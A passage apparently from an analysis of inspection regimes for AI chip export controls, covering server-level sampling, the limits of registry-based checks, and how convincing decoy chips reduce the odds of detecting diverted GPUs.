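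The formula also treats each check as independent, but chips in the same server usually travel together. Prosecutors allege that whole servers went to China. Testing all eight GPUs in one server therefore reveals little more than testing one, so an inspector should sample 59 servers rather than 59 GPUs. At half an hour per server, three inspectors working separately could finish in about 10 hours. They also have to draw the sample themselves, because an owner who chooses which racks to show will choose racks that will pass.

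Inspectors draw their sample from the registry, so they will never select a chip that was never registered. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar limit. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities in its early years contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors have one advantage with registered accelerators, because each has its own identity, and finding it in Singapore proves that it isn't in Shenzhen.

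The calculation's most important assumption is that inspectors recognise every decoy they check. If they recognise one with probability *r*, the chance of finding a missing chip falls to 1 − (1 − *rf*)ⁿ. With 5% of chips missing and decoys that pass half the time, 59 checks have about a 78% chance of finding one, and it takes 119 to get back to 95%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats every decoy as a new chance to notice something wrong. The decoys will probably all be built the same way, and a design that passes the test once will pass it again. If inspectors only read serial numbers and the stickers are convincing, *r* is close to zero, and they could check all 5,000 chips without finding anything.
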